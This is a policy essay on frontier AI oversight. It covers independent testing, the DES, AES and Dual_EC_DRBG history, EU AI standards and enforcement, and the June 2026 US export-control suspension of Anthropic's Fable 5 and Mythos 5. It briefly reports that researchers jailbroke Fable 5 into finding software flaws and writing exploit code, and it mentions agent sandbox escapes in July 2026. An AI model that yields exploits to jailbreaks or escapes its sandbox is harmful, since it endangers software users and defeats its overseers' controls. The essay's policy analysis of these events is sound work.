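In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It argues that no expert outside the agency could catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model avoid review, and one set too low would slow down harmless products.

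The order's wording is less clear than this. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director right after a phrase about determining the threshold. On a strict reading, the director determines only the threshold, and developers would ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. The unpublished framework may specify who makes that second decision. If it names another agency, the Federation's objection would be somewhat weaker, although that agency would still be applying a threshold that few people could examine.

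The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint FFRDCs, contractor-run research centres that work for government sponsors, as independent assessors. It suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have secure buildings and experience with AI and cyber security. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services after an independent assessment. In FedRAMP, the company being assessed usually pays the assessor. It would not pay an FFRDC, because FFRDCs' agreements restrict outside work.

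This would be a real gain in credibility with respect to the developers, but it would do less to make the assessment independent of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centres, and the agency itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre whose contract comes up for renewal every five years has a reason to avoid embarrassing its sponsor. Its specialists may also have spent their careers alongside the officials whose work they would check. The proposal would be stronger if a sponsor outside the Defense Department chose the assessor and the assessor could send its findings directly to the congressional intelligence committees.

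The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. The time could be a problem, because access lasts at most 30 days and UK AISI's automated tests alone can take up to two weeks. A second team would therefore struggle to repeat a full evaluation. It could instead check the benchmark and the threshold between releases, when no company is waiting, and then review a sample of individual decisions. That would catch a badly designed test without delaying every model, though it might miss an error in a single evaluation.

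The proposal's other half would be easier to carry out. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A hospital or power company could then see how to qualify. Publishing the criteria would not have to reveal anything about a model's hacking abilities.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA has been in a similar position before. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked the public to propose a cipher for the government's sensitive but unclassified data. It received nothing suitable, so it asked again in 1974, and IBM offered a design based on Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel. The bureau had few cryptographers of its own, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design in secret.

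The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a federal standard in 1977. It mixes each block of 64 bits with a secret key over 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is fairly simple to describe in equations, so the strength of DES depends heavily on the numbers in those tables.

The bureau published the whole cipher but not the reasons for choosing the numbers in its tables. Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it alone could read the messages. Alan Konheim of IBM recalled that the company sent the tables to Washington and they came back changed, but Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, insisted that the NSA had not dictated any of the design.

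Critics could see the other problem, the short key, for themselves. One version of Lucifer had a 128-bit key, but the DES key had only 56 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56 bits give 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. At 10¹² keys a second, it would try them all in about 20 hours. They estimated its cost at $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. The same machine would have needed about seven months to try every 64-bit key.

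A Senate committee with access to secret material investigated and published a summary in 1978. It found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. According to an NSA history that the government later declassified, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key, IBM had wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman's machine could have searched every 48-bit key in under five minutes.

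The truth about the tables came out around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference spreads through the rounds to work out the key. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but against the full DES it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Even small changes to the S-boxes could make the cipher much weaker.

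In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. As a result, many outsiders suspected for nearly twenty years that the tables had been sabotaged.

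Public critics were right that the DES key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. This weakness eventually ended the use of DES, and NIST chose the replacement through an open competition. Secret expertise had made the S-boxes resistant to an attack that outsiders did not know about, but that does not show that the NSA always deserved trust. In 2014 NIST dropped a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after cryptographers had shown that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door.

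The Senate inquiry is perhaps the most useful part of this history for Executive Order 14409, because it let people from outside the agency see the secret evidence. The committee's summary did not end the suspicion, which lasted until the attack and the design criteria were published, after secrecy had lost most of its value. A government could plan for eventual publication by setting a date to review each classified benchmark for release, perhaps when newer models can easily answer its questions.

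Encryption users faced the same difficulty again in December 2026, when the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in current use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the agency's call for upgrades, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A bank deciding how quickly to replace its systems cannot check that assessment until someone publishes the details of the discoveries.

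## Turning test methods into standards

Two results for the same AI model are comparable only if both testers used the same method. The AI institutes' joint exercises showed that small differences in method can change a score. A published standard could specify the details of the method in advance.

### The steps and how long they take

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which appoint the experts who write the standards. A university team with a good test therefore normally has to persuade a national body to propose it as a standard.

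| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and several must promise experts | About 3 months |
| Drafting | A working group writes and rewrites the text | Often a year or more |
| Committee comment | National bodies send objections, and the group answers them | 2 to 4 months per round |
| Enquiry | All member countries comment and vote on a nearly final text | 3 months |
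| Final vote | Members approve or reject the text | 2 months |
| Revision | Members confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | At least every 5 years |

The committee works by consensus, which under ISO's rules means that no important group keeps opposing a substantial point, even if agreement isn't unanimous. At the enquiry stage, two-thirds of the participating members must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

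European standards follow similar steps. For the first one written for the EU AI Act, the time from proposal to legal effect is about two years, even with the committee under heavy pressure to hurry. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. The European committee had adopted the proposal by September 2024, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The draft went out for comment in autumn 2025, as Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October.

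### How a voluntary standard gains force

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. A customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. In an American negligence case, a court may treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Legislators can also reward compliance. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it found a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk guidance for generative AI.

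The EU uses standards more systematically. Since 1985 its product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to "harmonised" standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it must prove that the method is good enough.

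In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott Construction, a dispute over defective building stone, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private organisations write it. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in free access to such standards. The European Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, so the public has no similar right to drafts or minutes. On this reading, the right to free access begins too late for the public to influence the text.

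### NIST and the ISO/IEC committee

NIST's best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress requested and NIST published in January 2023. The voluntary framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). It does not set a pass mark. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, after a change of government, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

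In 2025 NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts", which are meant to shorten the drafting step. NIST collects ideas from anyone, writes a fairly complete text, takes comments and then offers the text to a private standards organisation as a starting point. The first subjects were the documentation of models and datasets, and methods of testing. People who cannot attend years of committee meetings can comment on a zero draft, but they may lose their influence once a committee rewrites it.

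In January 2026, CAISI published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative for systems that act through software tools. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open technical protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a company investigating a deleted database, for example, needs to know which agent deleted it and on whose authority.

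The ISO/IEC committee SC 42 has worked on AI since 2017. Its most widely used standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Private auditors issue certificates for it, and Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. A certificate shows that the company has the required procedures and follows them, but it shows little about whether a particular model will help someone attack a power station.

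The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for the AI Act's article on quality management, because the standard and the Act define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO's general definition concerns uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act's concerns harm to people's health, safety or rights. A company can manage risks to its own objectives very well and still leave its customers to deal with the risk of harm. According to ETUC's 2024 newsletter, the European committee also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC.

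### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC, the two private organisations that write most European standards, run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. The European Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and an extended August 2025 deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith blamed the delays on the subject's complexity, limited resources, the committee's size and diversity, and legal requirements that no existing international work covered.

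In October 2025 the organisations' technical boards made an exception to their usual process, allowing a small group of active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and any of those drafts that did well at the enquiry to skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because a serious error found during the enquiry may take legal effect before anyone corrects it.

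The delay led the EU to change the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason the Act had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, denied that the EU was backing down and said companies needed the standards first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

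The Commission wanted the new duties to start only once the standards or other support were ready. Parliament and the member states set fixed dates instead, according to *AI governance*, a guide by the software company WunderGraph. Under the Commission's plan, a company that disliked the rules could have gained time by slowing down the committee. Fixed dates remove that incentive, and the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

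By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard to have received its reference, and it gives a presumption of conformity with just one article of the Act. A Luxembourg government list, published by Portail Qualité, shows that drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still under way. Germany's public enquiry on the risk-management draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had promised the key standards by the end of that year, which left only about seven weeks to deal with the comments.

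### The code of practice

None of these standards is meant specifically for frontier models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission relies on a code of practice instead.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led it. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society commented on successive drafts. The process ran from 30 September 2024 to 10 July 2025. It finished about two months late but took less than half as long as EN 18286. The experts could move faster because they had the final say over the wording and did not have to persuade national delegations. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

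The safety chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer first writes a framework for judging and limiting risks. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, compares the results with risk levels it defined beforehand, and adds safeguards and protection against theft. It then reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

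The code also covers the developer's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment to assign four separate jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the system works. The people in these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a product manager owns a risk, for instance, someone else must check how well that manager handles it.

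The code's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance by other means. Signatories can use the code as evidence of compliance, though only a harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity.

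### Immature science and crowded committees

A committee can make a test method a standard before anyone knows whether the method works. In about a year, the best models went from failing all of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises to completing most of them. A pass mark agreed at the start of that year would have been useless by the end, but a company could still have cited it, and a regulator bound by a presumption of conformity would have had to accept it.

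Defenders of early standards reply that a standard need not contain a pass mark. It can require testers to record how much computing power a model used, which tools it had and whether its safeguards were on, details that will matter whatever the next model can do. Most of the European work goes further and regulates the company's procedures. DIN's *AI Risk Management* describes a draft that requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The code of practice also lets developers define their own risk levels, within limits.

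Such a standard stays useful over time, but it leaves the most important decision with the company. Two developers could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It also fits poorly with the checklist that the European Commission uses to review standards, under which tests should be reproducible and requirements should apply to products rather than to a company's competence or resources. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, the level of technical detail was one of the main problems. For now, it seems worth standardizing reporting rules but mostly not pass marks.

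The other complaint is about who writes the standards. Companies can pay employees to attend meetings for years, and a multinational can place them in several national delegations. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% universities and 9% civil society. The European Commission responded with a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

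The two counts are hard to reconcile. The questionnaire relied on experts' descriptions of themselves, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee's platform can't resolve the difference because it records only which national body appointed each expert. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from meetings.

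The Commission argues that writing technical specifications takes industrial expertise and that companies are the main users of the specifications. It also funds some groups that can oppose those companies. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on standards of all kinds, and ETUC receives €366,000. Small Business Standards, another funded group, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. These groups have real influence, but a chair still depends on whoever has time to write the text. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would be an easy first step.

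### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST has run at least one standards process that even suspicious experts came to trust. When the Data Encryption Standard (DES) needed replacing, NIST chose its successor in public. Its September 1997 call asked for a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Anyone in the world could enter. Designers had to publish the complete cipher, explain their choices and, if they won, let everyone use it for free.

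NIST accepted 15 candidate ciphers in August 1998 and invited the public to break them. The entrants were among the world's best codebreakers, and each had a good reason to attack the others' ciphers. Audience members worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. Researchers found serious weaknesses in several others, including FROG and LOKI97. In August 1999 NIST announced five finalists.

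Like DES, the finalists work in repeated rounds, so cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many they can break. The safety margin is the number of additional rounds in the full version.

| Finalist | Designers | Rounds in the full cipher | Rounds reached by the best public attack in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 16 core rounds, plus simpler mixing | 11 core rounds |
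| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | 15 |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 10, with a 128-bit key | 7 |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | 9 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues | 16 | 6 |

Most of these attacks needed far more computing power than anyone had, but they let people compare the candidates. Serpent had the widest security margin but ran slowly in software. Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, had a narrower margin that NIST judged adequate, and it ran fast on everything from smart cards to servers. At the last conference, in April 2000, 86 participants rated Rijndael favourably and 10 unfavourably, and no other finalist received as many favourable ratings. NIST chose it that October, published its reasons at length and issued it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. The NSA had also reviewed the finalists, but others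 could judge their strength without relying on its assessment. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for secret government information.

NIST used the same method for ciphers that could resist a future quantum computer, which would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. It called for proposals in 2016, accepted 69 the following year, and published its first three standards in August 2024. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core, although the idea behind SIKE had been public for more than ten years. A cipher that has survived public attack may still have a fatal flaw, and a competition can only make it more likely that someone finds the flaw early. In March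 2025 NIST therefore chose a backup, HQC, which relies on different mathematics from its main choice.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict a program's keys doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. It was far slower than the other three, and cryptographers soon noticed that its output was not quite random.

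The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number s and two published points, P and Q. It calculates sP to get its next secret number, s′, then calculates s′Q and drops 16 bits from the result to get its output.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. From one output, they can try all 2¹⁶ (65,536) possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point s′Q. Multiplying it by e gives s′P, which contains the generator's next secret number. After checking the candidates against a little more output, they can predict everything that follows. Nobody can work out e from P and Q, but whoever chose the two points could have started with e.

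The NSA had supplied the points and did not explain how it chose them. In 2004 a member of the drafting group told John Kelsey of NIST that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating Q, one of the points. The member said he could not discuss this publicly. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a conference in August 2007, but NIST kept the method. The standard let users generate their own points, but products had to use the published ones to pass government validation.

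In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put a back door into a 2006 standard. Within days, NIST advised against using the standard's suspect random number generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from its recommendations. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product. No one has published the secret number e, so the evidence that the NSA has it is circumstantial, though strong.

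The back door built for the NSA also gave somebody else a convenient place to install their own. In December 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own in 2012.

NIST published both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG in full and invited comments, so publication alone can't explain why people trusted only AES. The AES designers came from outside the agencies, justified the constants in their ciphers and faced rivals who wanted to find flaws in their work. NIST had no favourite to protect and could reject any candidate. Dual_EC_DRBG had one sponsor and an unexplained constant, and NIST had too few specialists of its own to argue with the sponsor. The public process worked in that outsiders found the problem within about a year, but NIST had no duty to act on it. Outside experts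 who reviewed the affair in 2014 recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and feel free to refuse the NSA's advice.

### What a public contest could test in AI

Cryptographers agree that a cipher is broken if someone can find the key, or tell the cipher's output from random numbers, with less work than trying every key. Anyone can repeat the attack. AI safety as a whole has nothing comparable, and its questions can be much vaguer, such as whether a model would deceive its users in a situation no tester has thought of.

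Resistance to jailbreaks comes closer to suiting a contest like the one for AES. The organisers could list the forbidden answers, set a budget for attackers and count the successful attacks. Judging by UK AISI's tests, such a contest might have no winner, but it could still rank models by how much work an attack took. Publishing the attacks would be harder. The AES candidates weren't yet protecting anyone's data, so attackers could publish their findings immediately. A working jailbreak for a product with millions of users has to stay secret until the developer fixes it, and by then the developer may have changed the model as well.

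The best candidate for an AES-style competition is probably the sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run an agent. A sandbox is ordinary software that its designers can publish in full, and it can stay the same while the models inside it change. Failure is also easy to identify, because testers can check whether an agent has reached the outside network. NIST could invite designs from anyone, let people and AI agents attack them for a year, and recommend those that hold up. DARPA's AI Forge already lists secure sandboxes among its research challenges, and after the escapes of July 2026 both companies and institutes would have an obvious use for the result. However, a good sandbox would not stop an agent from causing harm through access its users have deliberately given it.

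## Permitting, restricting or stopping a release

However good the tests of a frontier model are, someone still has to decide whether to release it. Public bodies can influence that decision by requiring approval before release, restricting a model already in use, or punishing a developer that breaks a rule.

| Power | What triggers it | What evidence it needs | Who usually decides | How the developer appeals |
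|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | An application to release or operate a product | The applicant shows that the product meets the safety conditions | A specialist regulator | It challenges the refusal, while the product stays off the market |
| Restriction after release | News of a serious danger or breach | The authority shows grounds for concern, often before it has full proof | A regulator, or a court at its request | It challenges the order, usually while obeying it |
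| Penalty | A breach of a legal duty | The authority proves the breach, and often that it was deliberate or careless | A regulator or a court | It appeals against the finding or the amount |

If the evidence is unclear, prior approval makes the developer wait, while the other two powers leave the public exposed until the authority can justify acting. A restriction or a fine also cannot retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

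### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models and fine their developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. But the AI Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

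The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, normally starts by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. It has to state what it wants, why, by when, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can demand access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or, if necessary, access to the source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

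Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Office may talk to the developer first, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes in those talks binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it a chance to answer preliminary findings. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless a judge orders it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

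National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. If a Spanish firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the Spanish authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office supervises both if the same company made them, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Appeals against a national authority's decisions go to that country's courts.

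The Office first used its powers in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the Office. One set of requests for information concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

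According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. By early December there was no public sign that it had begun a formal evaluation or imposed a restriction or fine. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, but the Office is under pressure from both sides. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to act early, arguing that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. President Trump, meanwhile, had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

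### The June letter to Anthropic

The United States had no such law when its government stopped two frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber security. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

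Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took these concerns to the White House. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model, in America or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

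Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

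The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve this letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the government had acted on a phone call and said it had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

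It is hard to establish how much the test results mattered. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the same jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts.

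Anthropic then repeated the Amazon researchers' work on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Tests a company runs in its own defence deserve some suspicion, but outsiders could check these because the other models were already available. Anthropic also reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the order.

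In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

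No court ruled on the export controls. Legion, a legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the loss of Fable 5 an "existential" harm (filing quoted in Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the controls were lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

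### What a trade power leaves out

The government feared that someone would bypass Fable's safeguards and carry out a cyberattack, but under export law it had to restrict access by nationality. Taken literally, the letter let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but cut off a Canadian programmer at an American company. It also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw in the safeguards.

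It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring such access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

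The department could reply that access to Fable gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. The essay also notes that the regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries.

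A law written to restrict AI releases would probably define how serious a danger must be before the government can act, and require the government to give written reasons. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and other developers can't tell whether they are now expected to make the same promises.

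America's allies lost access too, including some that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security.

The main advantage of export control was that it was available and quick. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls it the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting months for a new law would have been reckless. Kessler also told Congress that developers now know his bureau can act against them if they ignore the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order. That probably encourages cooperation, but it makes the scheme less voluntary than it looks. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said that this should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

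### Should a frontier model need permission?

American politicians have since proposed several laws to replace this improvisation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block models and override state AI laws. The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill from November, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release and again after substantial changes. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

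Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, and Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies want a new department to issue permits for advanced AI work. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

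The Fable case is a fairly good argument for prior approval. When the letter arrived three days after the launch, companies had already built Fable 5 into their products and had to find every connection to it. A refusal before release would have disappointed them but would not have broken anything they relied on.

Approval before release relies on tests, which can miss weaknesses. Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way round them within days. A regulator that had approved the model would also have needed the power to restrict it after release, and might have been reluctant to admit its mistake.

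Opponents of prior approval worry most about delay, which also affects people who would use a model to repair software or study diseases. The House bill limits the review to 30 days, extendable once by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. The automatic release seems reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off later, but much riskier for open weights.

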